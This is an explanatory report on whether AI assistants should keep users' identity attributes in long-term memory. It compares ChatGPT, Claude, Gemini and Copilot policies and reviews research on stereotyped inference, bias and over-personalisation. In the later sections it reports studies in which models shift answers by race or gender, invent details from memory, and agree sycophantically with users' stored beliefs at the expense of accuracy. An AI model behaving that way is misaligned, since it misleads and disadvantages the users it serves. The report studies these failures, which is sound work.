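# Should an AI assistant store a user's identity attributes in long-term memory?

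## What an assistant's memory is, and what counts as an identity attribute

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. An assistant's long-term memory is the information about a user that it keeps and reuses after the conversation in which the user gave it. The language model inside the assistant retains nothing between conversations, so the surrounding software gives it this information as text alongside the user's latest message. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) dates the first version of memory in ChatGPT to April 2024, and the other three assistants now have memory as well.

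In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella labelled 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users and found that most were mundane. But people also tell an assistant that they are pregnant, Muslim or seventy, usually because the answer depends on it, and the assistant may then store the fact for years. Storing it saves the user from repeating it and can stop the assistant from guessing. It also creates a record that a court, government, thief, advertiser or later owner of the company may get access to.

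The example throughout this report is Robin, an invented user. She is a student in the United States, and over a few months she has told her assistant that she uses she/her pronouns, is blind, is pregnant, is on a student visa, and is 23.

### What happens to one sentence

Suppose Robin uploads a chart from a statistics course and types "I'm blind, so describe the chart in words." The assistant describes the chart. The provider also saves her message in the chat log, its record of the conversation, whether memory is on or off. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner. Google (2026) sets the same default for Gemini chats, and users can lengthen or shorten it.

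The software may then make a memory entry, which is one stored note about the user. When it does so depends on the product. Claude now adds to memory during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*; an older version summarised conversations after they ended. ChatGPT's memory began with saved notes, which the model wrote during the chat and only on a strong cue, such as the word "remember". Robin's sentence has no such cue. She was explaining a request and may not have thought of it as something to keep. In April 2025, though, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out context from past chats without anyone asking, and a stronger version followed in June 2026. This process can pick up a passing remark like Robin's. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created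 96% of 2,050 entries from 80 users without a request.

The note doesn't have to repeat the user's words. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, describes telling Gemini in Afrikaans about two cats and later finding the fact saved in English. From Robin's sentence, the system could write "the user is blind", "describe charts in words", or a line that combines them.

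Three weeks later Robin opens a new conversation, attaches a spreadsheet and asks what it shows. As OpenAI explains in *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, relevant information from earlier conversations "may be added to new ones", much like a user's standing instructions. The model receives the note, the file and the question together, and it answers in sentences where it might otherwise have drawn a graph. It does not receive everything on file each time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system looks for remembered context when that is likely to improve the answer. It may also use remembered details to word a web search, such as a location or a diet when someone wants a restaurant. So a fact that Robin gave for one chart could later affect how the system words a search for her.

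### Chat log, saved entries, past chats and summary

An assistant's "memory" can refer to several stores that behave differently. A saved entry is a separate note that stays until the user deletes it. When an assistant refers to past chats, it draws on old conversations without a fixed note, and what it takes from them can change as the system updates its estimate of what is useful. Claude also lets paying users search past conversations, and it retrieves passages when the user asks about them.

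The written summary is the newest of these. ChatGPT's, introduced in 2026, is a page of prose about the user that the background process writes and the user can correct. OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details, so a fact missing from it may still influence answers. Google began rolling out a similar page for Gemini in November 2026, officially for adults in the US on a paid plan, as Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026). It covers where users live, their interests, their health and their preferences, and Ellis notes that it draws on connected apps as well as chats.

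Robin's blindness could be recorded in all of these at once, or only in the chat log, where the assistant might still find it by referring to past chats.

The provider already holds her sentence in the log, but Garimella argues that a memory entry adds risk because memory is persistent, structured and reused across chats. Someone can read the list "blind, pregnant, student visa" in seconds, while the same facts in the log are scattered over months of talk about coursework. Claude also keeps memory entries after the user deletes the chat they came from. Added exposure is the access to a fact that a memory entry makes possible beyond what the chat logs already allow.

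### Identity attributes, stated and inferred

An identity attribute is a fact, such as gender, race, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation or immigration status, that puts the user in a group which law or prejudice may single out. The term doesn't cover other facts about a person, such as a job or a hobby. All five of Robin's facts are identity attributes.

They are also stated attributes, because Robin told the assistant about them. An inferred attribute is one that the model has guessed from names, topics, dialect or other cues. If Robin had only asked which screen readers work well with spreadsheets, a note reading "the user is blind" would be an inference, and possibly a wrong one, because teachers and web developers ask that too. Unless the system records where each note came from, nobody reading the notes can tell stated attributes from inferred ones.

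A stated attribute can also become an inferred one over time. OpenAI built its 2026 system to revise notes as dates pass, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip. That is sensible for travel, but if a system did the same with a note from March that Robin is pregnant, by December it would be guessing that she has a child, which she never said and which may be untrue.

### Naming the attribute or only the instruction

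An identity entry names the attribute ("the user is blind"), while an instruction entry records what to do without naming it ("describe images in words"). Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of both forms: "Always give me vegetarian recipes" is an instruction, and "I'm an English teacher" is a fact about the person. The instruction entry reveals less about the user, but the identity entry is more useful in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a model that receives "the user is blind" has reason to avoid "click the green button", which an instruction about images does not cover.

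A stored instruction can reveal less than a stored identity attribute, but how much less depends on the instruction. "Only suggest halal food" doesn't mention religion, yet few people other than Muslims would want it, so someone reading the entry learns roughly as much as they would from "the user is Muslim." "Vegetarian recipes" reveals far less, because people of all religions and none avoid meat. A workable test is how much more common the entry would be among people who have the attribute than among people who don't. By that test, an assistant that treats religion as sensitive should treat a halal diet the same way. Microsoft reasons similarly when it advises Copilot users against sharing data that "might reveal" race, religion, sexual orientation or health status. Anthropic counts even a gluten allergy as a sensitive topic.

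The stored instruction "Describe images in words" doesn't necessarily reveal that a user is blind, since many sighted people listen to an assistant while driving or cooking. "Refer to the user as she" is also an instruction, but it reveals the user's gender almost as clearly as storing the attribute itself.

A first name can suggest identity attributes but is not one itself. Fatima, for example, suggests a gender and a religion, while Robin suggests very little. Anything a model concludes from the name is an inferred attribute. The companies treat names as ordinary information. Microsoft lists the name among the details that Copilot remembers, and ChatGPT may use the name on the account even if the user never mentions it in a chat. An assistant that keeps the name but discards the user's stated gender can then only guess the gender from the name.

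Home towns work similarly. The place where someone lives now is mostly practical information, as in OpenAI's example of a user near San Francisco who gets local suggestions, but the place where they grew up can point to nationality or ethnicity. A model could guess Robin's immigration status from a foreign home town, a campus address and a question about work permits, even if she had never mentioned the visa.

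### What the four assistants do by default

Memory is on by default for most individual users. Claude's is on by default in the Free, Pro and Max plans and off in the Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Copilot's memory is on for signed-in users wherever Microsoft offers it, which excludes Brazil, Israel, South Korea and a few other countries. When Google extended Gemini's use of past chats to all users in Canada, it turned the feature on by default, according to *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. For the EU and the UK, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the user's consent as the legal basis for Memory. ChatGPT's settings vary with plan, region and workspace, and OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces.

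The companies differ more on sensitive facts. Claude does not store health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. With the setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information. Anthropic excludes government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status even if the user asks Claude to store them. Microsoft says Copilot does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data", and its examples of topics kept out of personalisation include age, gender, race, sexual orientation, health and politics. The exception is Copilot Health, an optional feature that uses a health profile the user can view and delete.

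When Memory is on, Google's Gemini "may use sensitive info" from the user's chats. Google advises people to use a temporary chat for anything they do not want Gemini to remember.

In the help page for *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a personalised end-of-year review, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT "not to proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. On its main help page about memory, OpenAI gives no such assurance and warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if the user shares it. Both statements can be true if training makes unrequested storage rarer without ruling it out, which is generally how training works. It is less clear whether the training also applies to what ChatGPT draws from old chats, since it may use them without saving a separate memory entry.

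The table shows how these rules apply to Robin. Gemini has no column because its rules allow all five facts. "Unclear" means the company's examples of sensitive information do not plainly cover the fact.

| Robin's fact | Claude | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Only with sensitive topics on | Not stored | Unclear |
| Blindness | Only with sensitive topics on | Only in Copilot Health | Only if she asks |
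| Pregnancy | Only with sensitive topics on | Only in Copilot Health | Only if she asks |
| Student visa | Never | Unclear | Unclear |
| Age | Probably stored | Not stored | Unclear |

Claude and Copilot differ on age, which Microsoft names as sensitive and Anthropic does not. Some of the other cells involve judgement. For instance, Anthropic lists gender identity, and counting "she/her" under that rule is an interpretation, though a natural one.

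### Four possible policies

An assistant's designer can choose among four policies for any identity attribute, and nothing forces the same choice for all of them.

Under the first policy, never store, the assistant uses the fact in the current conversation but makes no memory entry, even if the user asks for one. Claude applies this to immigration status. The chat log still contains the fact, so the policy keeps it out of later conversations only if the assistant also ignores it when referring to past chats. Microsoft describes filters that remove sensitive content from past Copilot conversations before they are used for personalisation.

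Storing identity attributes only when asked leaves the decision with the user, but a request can cover one fact or many. Robin might say "remember that I'm blind", which covers one fact. Or she might turn on Claude's setting for sensitive topics because she is tired of explaining her blindness, and so also allow entries on her pregnancy, religion and politics. The notices let her catch an unwanted entry after Claude has saved it. Asking for each fact separately gives narrower consent but takes her more effort.

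Storing by default means the system saves whatever seems useful and the user removes what she does not want. Gemini comes closest to this for sensitive facts. Storing by default serves people who would never open a settings page, including those who would have objected if they had known.

The last policy is to remember for one conversation. The assistant uses the fact until the chat ends, but doesn't save it to memory or draw on the chat later. All of the big assistants except Copilot have a documented mode of roughly this kind, called a temporary or incognito chat, although the provider may keep a copy for a while (72 hours in Gemini's case). ChatGPT also lets the user choose to have a temporary chat read existing memories without creating new ones. Robin could keep her blindness in memory, open a temporary chat to ask about her pregnancy, and still have charts described in words.

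## Whether a stored statement prevents wrong guesses about the user

Robin's assistant has to answer her whether or not it knows who she is. The main argument for letting it store identity attributes is that it will otherwise guess, and that a wrong guess gives her a worse answer. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Models form a picture of the user even when the user has said nothing about who they are.
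2. That picture follows stereotypes and is often wrong.
3. A wrong picture makes answers worse.
4. A statement from the user corrects the picture.
5. The correction disappears when the conversation ends, unless the assistant stores it.

Every step has to hold for an attribute before the argument supports storing it, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

### What models guess from topics and wording

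In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 short conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 (7 to 9 billion parameters). Each simulated user introduced themselves, then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The study covered 13 groups across four attributes (age, gender, race and socio-economic status). The researchers varied what the introduction revealed and whether the topics were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men.

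| Introduction | Topics | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| States no group | Neutral, such as bread | The starting point for comparison |
| States no group | Stereotyped | Whether topics alone produce a guess |
| States a group | Neutral | Whether the model keeps what the user said |
| States a group | Stereotyped for a different group | Whether the statement or the stereotype wins |

The researchers mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one fact from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. At several points they added the words "I think the race of this user is" (or the age, and so on) and used the probe to predict the group. They had trained the probes only on introductions, some of which stated a group and some of which didn't, so a probe could also return "no information". They also checked which group the model rated most likely as the next word,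 and they asked the models both direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user's culture.

When the user stated no identity and the topics were stereotypically Asian, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. Llama's probe did so in 24.6% of the stereotyped conversations by the end, and never with neutral topics. Users would see little of this in the models' answers. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, but when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking an assistant directly is therefore a poor way to learn what it assumes about the user.

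Probes can mislead, though. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a 2024 result in which probes read users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama 2 with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences, without using a language model, did almost as well, so the probes' accuracy did not establish that Llama 2 represented these attributes. This is less of a problem for Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose probes were trained only on introductions. Such a probe could not connect miso soup with Asian people unless the model had already made that association. However, on neutral topics, their probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" as the user's age.

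A model's guesses about a user can change its answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote matched conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a piece of slang. They asked five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to recommend films. Hints that the user was Black, or was a child, changed the recommendations on all five models, but hints that the user was white changed them on none, perhaps because the models' default list already resembles what they would recommend to a white user. Hints that changed a model's internal state more also tended to change the films more, and removing the internal change suppressed the effect on some models.

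These experiments cannot measure how often the guesses are wrong, because invented users have no true identity. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 real users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model guess such facts about each user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

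Most of the model's errors involved users who did not fit its defaults. It classified half of the women as men. It misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or older. Its explanations relied on four stereotypes: that technical content comes from men, technical skill from Westerners, fluent English from Americans, and contemporary interests from young people.

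The researchers told the model to guess, so an assistant helping with a spreadsheet may assume less. The pattern is still relevant to Robin. A model would probably get her age right. Her statistics homework would make it more likely to guess "male", and her fluent English would make it more likely to guess "American" and miss that she has a visa. Nothing in that list would lead it to guess that she is blind.

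Models also assume gender when they write about other people. *ProText* (2026) tested models on long texts that used "they" or no pronoun for the main character. The models often added a gendered pronoun, "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, and tended to use "he" when the text said only "healthcare worker".

### When a wrong guess makes the answer worse

A guess about race or gender can change an answer that should be the same for everyone. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) by placing each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. The right answers did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor had checked the medical ones. In some of the five fields, answers differed between Black and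 white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance would produce a difference on about one question in twenty. For the same symptoms, the models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits.

The differences were mostly small. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, so the share of affected questions would be lower in ordinary use. Some of the people may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, so the results may reflect stated identities as well as guessed ones.

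*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on health, salary and legal questions, with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompts signalled race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation, or a note in the style of a memory entry, such as "User is a Black male". Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and the explicit note often produced one, and in GPT-5.2's legal answers the direction of the difference also depended on the cue.

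If a model's answers about benefits are less favourable to women, Robin gains nothing from a stored note confirming that she is a woman. In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, an explicit note could produce a gap that a name alone had not. A correct statement can therefore do harm, as the next section discusses. Correcting a guess helps only when the fact ought to change the answer. Robin's pregnancy should affect advice about which medicines she can safely take, but not advice about her pay.

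The evidence is much more favourable for facts that should affect the answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, wrote 14,000 scenarios in which a person asks for advice about health, money, relationships and other serious matters. Six models answered each question twice, once with only the question and once with a profile of the person as well. The profile raised the average safety score from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5, and all six models improved.

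That result does not show that every identity attribute is worth having. The profiles had ten fields, including age, gender, health, emotional state, job, marital status and history of self-harm, and Wu and colleagues found that the fields did not contribute equally. The scoring also rewarded answers that fitted the person's circumstances, which a model with no profile can hardly achieve. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which tested eight frontier models that take both images and text, also scored how well answers fitted the person. Without the user's background, the models scored near the bottom of that scale.

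However, that test had a second finding, which doesn't depend on the scoring. No model reliably worked out a user's hidden vulnerabilities from the picture and the conversation. Instead, the models gave general warnings that would have suited anyone. For attributes like pregnancy, then, the usual mistake is to make no guess and treat the user as an average person, so calling it a wrong guess is slightly misleading.

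How much this matters depends on how far the user is from average. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the rater scored the advice about 5, or "safe". Given user profiles written by health and finance professionals, it scored the same advice 5 or 6 for users with few vulnerabilities and 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. The numbers depend on the rating model, which the researchers did not check against human experts, but the gap between the two groups went in the same direction for all three advice-giving models in both fields.

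### How far a statement corrects the picture

In the conversations Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, the models mostly retained the group the user had stated. After six rounds on neutral topics, a probe on Llama still detected that group more than 90% of the time for every attribute. For OLMo, the figure for age fell to 67%. On the next-word measure, gender lasted least well, and by the end Gemma still favoured the stated gender in only 69% of conversations.

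Stating a person's pronouns works well when they are "he" or "she". In the texts that *ProText* used, misgendering fell below 5% once the text contained either pronoun. Statements work less well for less common pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes an older benchmark that gave models a person's pronouns and asked them to fill in the right one. They did so about 76% of the time for "he" and "she", 31% for gender-neutral pronouns and under 8% for newer ones such as "xe". Those were earlier models, but the statement was least reliable for the people who most need it.

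A model may also act on a stated attribute that it would have ignored if it had only inferred it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that listen to speech. The models could generally tell a speaker's gender from the voice but adapted their answers to it only weakly. When the researchers stated the gender, the models adapted much more. This is good for Robin's screen reader, but less good when the stored attribute is gender and the question has nothing to do with it.

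A model can still guess a user's identity from stereotypes after the user has stated it. When the topics of a conversation pointed to a different gender from the one the user had stated, Llama's probe read the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma did worse. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe read the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24 to 39%. Mentions of the stereotyped gender in Gemma's answers also rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. A memory entry reaches the model as a line of text, much like the users' introductions, so there is no reason to think it would be immune to stereotypes.

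Users encounter the same failure in practice. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about their use of AI assistants. Five had stated a physical constraint that the assistant then ignored. One participant had described their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later said they felt unwell, the assistant advised them to get up and take a walk. Another, who cannot stand, had named their condition, but the assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

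Tests of safety advice show a similar shortfall. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a rater who knew nothing about them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models often failed to answer safely for a particular user even when given that user's profile, although prompting them to reason step by step before answering helped.

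A statement still helps. In the conversations Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, stereotypes had less influence overall once the user had stated a group, and safety scores improved. Even in Llama's worst case, the probe read the wrong gender in only a minority of conversations. The evidence supports a weaker version of the fourth step, in which a statement makes the model more likely to represent the user's group correctly, but the model may still drop that group when the topic suggests a different one.

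Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of the user's statement by changing the model's internal state, a method called steering. A trained probe has a set of weights for each group, which form a direction in that internal state. The researchers multiplied the weights for the user's stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the internal state while the model was writing. By the end of the conversation, despite the contrary topics, the models favoured the stated group as the next word in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. When the researchers set the factor too high, the answer was reduced to the group's name.

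They then tried the same method on users who had stated nothing, steering towards "no information", but this mostly failed. In answers to indirect questions, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. In these three models, at least, replacing a stereotype with a fact was easier than just removing the stereotype. Steering towards the right group also requires someone to have stated it, so in a new conversation the user has to state it again or the system has to have stored it.

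### Saying it again in every conversation

The last step of the argument is nearly true by definition, because the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Without storage, the user has to repeat the statement, and how much of a burden that is depends on who they are and what they need.

Seven of the 12 people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again. A blind participant whose free account kept forgetting said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Some participants type slowly, so each repetition takes effort. The researchers argue that memory is an accessibility feature for these users, and that designers who weaken it to protect privacy should consider the burden on them. The sample was small and used to technology, so the counts show only that the burden exists.

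Some participants did not mind repeating themselves, or had little need to. One used ChatGPT without an account and another gave instructions afresh in each session, both deliberately, to leave less information behind. A third, blind from birth, found that assistants had improved so much that explaining was often unnecessary. A participant with hearing loss had never mentioned it, because typing already suited them. The case for storing an attribute is strongest when it affects almost every conversation, as Robin's blindness does. Her pregnancy matters in fewer conversations and for a limited time.

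Users often want to avoid repeating an instruction. When asked whether they had disclosed a disability, six of the 12 participants described telling the assistant what they needed, such as text without stray asterisks for a screen reader. One had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but never named the underlying condition. Some participants did name a diagnosis because they expected the model to account for its implications. But the warning about standing up too quickly came after one such disclosure, so naming a diagnosis does not always lead the model to account for them.

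An assistant that draws on past chats could preserve the correction without a saved entry, but the provider would still have to keep and reuse what Robin said.

### Could the assistant ask, or stay neutral?

An assistant could avoid both guessing and keeping a long-term record by asking the user when it needs to know something. Wu and colleagues built a system that holds back its answer until it has enough information and chooses which facts to request first. The average safety score rose from 2.86 to 3.56 when the system could hold back, and to 3.77 when it also chose its questions well, asking an average of 2.7 per user. The total gain was roughly three quarters of the gain from giving the model a full profile.

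So asking is a serious alternative to storing, particularly for rare, important questions. But unless the assistant stores the user's answers, they are also lost when the conversation ends, and it will ask the same person those 2.7 questions again next time. A blind user with a chart would then face the repetition that memory was supposed to end. Some questions are also unwelcome. In the interviews by Taheri and colleagues, nobody suggested that an assistant should ask about disability. One participant said they would have answered, and another was uncomfortable with the idea. Questions about pregnancy or immigration status could easily be even less welcome.

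Assistants currently ask users few questions, partly by design. In the version of its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave) that *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, OpenAI told the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request was unclear, the assistant should usually attempt the task and say what information would help. This is sensible for most requests, but it means that a wrong assumption about the user often ends up in the answer, and the user has to notice it.

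It is hard to keep a model neutral about a user's demographics. Yan and colleagues told models to ignore demographics, but this sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Attempts to steer models towards "no information" also failed, and models add pronouns to texts written without them. If hints that a user is white change nothing because the default list already suits white users, then the default list is not neutral.

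Neutrality is still the right aim for questions like salary, where the user's identity should not affect the answer but a stored statement might change it. Neutrality would not help with Robin's chart, because an answer that ignores her blindness is wrong.

Storing a few facts about a user can also encourage a model to make up others. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models 30 requests for advice from ten invented people, with and without a short memory of the person. Memory made answers more useful and reduced the share with harmful advice from between 5 and 19%, depending on the model, to between 2 and 13%. But the share of answers with invented details rose from 1% or less to between 3.7 and 11.7%, and every model mentioned fewer of the relevant facts it was missing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 had a note that a 67-year-old user was in remission from cancer.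 It mentioned the cancer, then drafted the vaccine refusal letter he had requested without asking which vaccines he meant or what his oncologist thought.

Litvak and Liu reduced the problem by adding a short list of the kinds of fact an assistant might lack, such as health, deadlines, dependants and past attempts, and marking each gap as unknown. The models then raised about twice as many missing facts, and invented details fell to between 1.7 and 4.0% with the memory still in place. Robin's memory could likewise record her blindness and mark the rest of her health as unknown, which would give the assistant a reason to ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine.

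## When a remembered identity makes answers worse

The five-step argument for storing identity attributes ends with a fact in memory. The further conclusion that storage leads to better answers depends on an unstated premise, that a correct stored attribute improves the replies it affects.

That premise holds only if the system stores the fact in a form that won't mislead. In a later conversation, the system also has to retrieve the fact, or add it to the model's input, only when the model may need it. The model then has to let the fact affect the reply only where it should.

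### Storing, retrieving and using

A stored attribute can be wrong even when the user was sincere. Suppose Robin says that her student visa bars her from all paid work, and the assistant explains that it allows some campus jobs. An entry reading "the user cannot work" would match what she said but leave out the correction.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception about science, medicine or morals. They ran these through three commercial memory systems and then asked a model about the same point. Without any context, GPT-5.2 answered most of the questions correctly. On the moral questions, it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% when it received only the short notes extracted by a system called Mem0. On the science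 questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. Mem0's results were similar whether or not the assistant had disputed the claim, which suggests that the notes kept the claim and dropped the reply. The study tested mistaken beliefs, not identity attributes, but a memory system extracts both in the same way.

Retrieval goes wrong when the system fetches entries unrelated to the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages. The memory systems still returned entries for questions like this, most of them barely related. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping unneeded personal details out of such replies. It scored 77.6 with a simple retrieval system and 38.0 with a more elaborate one.

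Even when the system has stored and retrieved the right entry, the model may misapply it. For example, a user's preference for brief writing should not shorten a team report that has detailed requirements. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors of an 8-billion-parameter model with three memory systems and found that 61 to 62% of them came after the system had retrieved the relevant entry, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented them.

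### When a profile should change nothing

The clearest evidence about identity comes from questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used two established tests of emotional intelligence. The first has 42 short scenarios and asks what the person in each would feel. For example, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the right answer is joy. The second has 44 scenarios and asks how best to handle anger, sadness, fear or disgust. The researchers rewrote these in the first person, so that the model was advising its own user. Nine annotators then looked for questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and the researchers removed nine questions from each test.

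The researchers wrote 30 user profiles, each in an advantaged version (wealthy and well connected, for example) and a disadvantaged one, and gave them to the models as remembered information. On the first test, adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
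|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 83 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85 | 65 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 59 | 66 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, adding any profile lowered scores far more than switching from the advantaged profile to the disadvantaged one. Claude's gap between the two groups was 2.7 points, less than one question on a test with 33 questions left. Of the seven models with a significant gap, six did better for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, and Qwen2.5 did better for disadvantaged users, by 6.9 points.

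These profiles were full biographies, and a single entry such as "the user is blind" might have less effect. But profiles that combined only gender, age, religion and ethnicity also affected the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women and non-binary users worse emotional advice than it gave men. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim users, while a small Qwen model showed the opposite pattern. These models are now old, and the direction of the bias varied so much that nobody could predict it for a newer model without testing.

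Fang and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it towards the better one. In their 500 training examples, the better answer was correct, uninfluenced by the user's profile, and explicit that the profile was irrelevant. In a small Qwen model, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. In a small Gemma model, it went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 in favour of disadvantaged ones. Both models scored higher on the emotional test when they had a profile, but became 2 to 4 points worse at following instructions. The researchers did not test questions where the profile should change the answer.

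### The same attribute in two requests

An assistant that ignored identity everywhere would also give wrong answers. The US military draft applies only to men, so an assistant that told Robin and her brother the same thing about it would mislead one of them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, tested ten models on 16,000 questions. It found that treating groups differently when there is good reason to is a separate ability from avoiding bias, and that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at it.

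Robin's gender therefore matters when she asks about the draft, but it shouldn't change the answer when she asks how a friend is likely to feel about a promotion or how to word a request for a deadline extension.

Her blindness, by contrast, affects the form of almost every reply but the substance of few. If she asks which careers suit someone who enjoys statistics, she needs an answer her screen reader can handle, but she may well want the same list of careers as anyone else. An instruction entry such as "describe images in words" is unlikely to make the model shorten that list. An identity entry is more likely to, though it is also more broadly useful, as described earlier.

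### Agreement, stray details and narrower answers

Researchers call it over-personalisation when an assistant uses personal information that the request did not call for. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two forms of it: leakage between domains, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, and sycophancy, where a stored belief or attribute leads the model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The median model failed 53% of the leakage tests and 97.8% of the sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% and 59%.

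Those rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures and counted a failure if any one of three replies went wrong. Comparing abilities is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the 18 models at using memories when it needed them, failing on only 2% of those questions, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy tests. Evidently, a model that is good at using memories is not always good at ignoring them when it should. Memories about identity produced sycophancy in 96% of tests, only slightly more than the 93% for professional and cultural memories.

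*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, tested whether users mind a model using their memories. It had 87 participants and used their own past ChatGPT questions and their own memories. For each question, a model wrote one reply with nine retrieved memories and one without, and the participant chose between them without being told to favour the personal one. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

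| Instruction to the model | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Participants' preference for replies with memory fell as personalisation increased, and even under the conservative instruction they preferred those replies only slightly more often than replies without memory. The results varied widely between models. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports that AI judges favoured replies with memory more often than people did. GPT-5.2 chose the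 reply with memory in 67.2% of comparisons, against 45.0% for the participants, so a company that tunes its assistant with automated judges could easily make it personalise too much.

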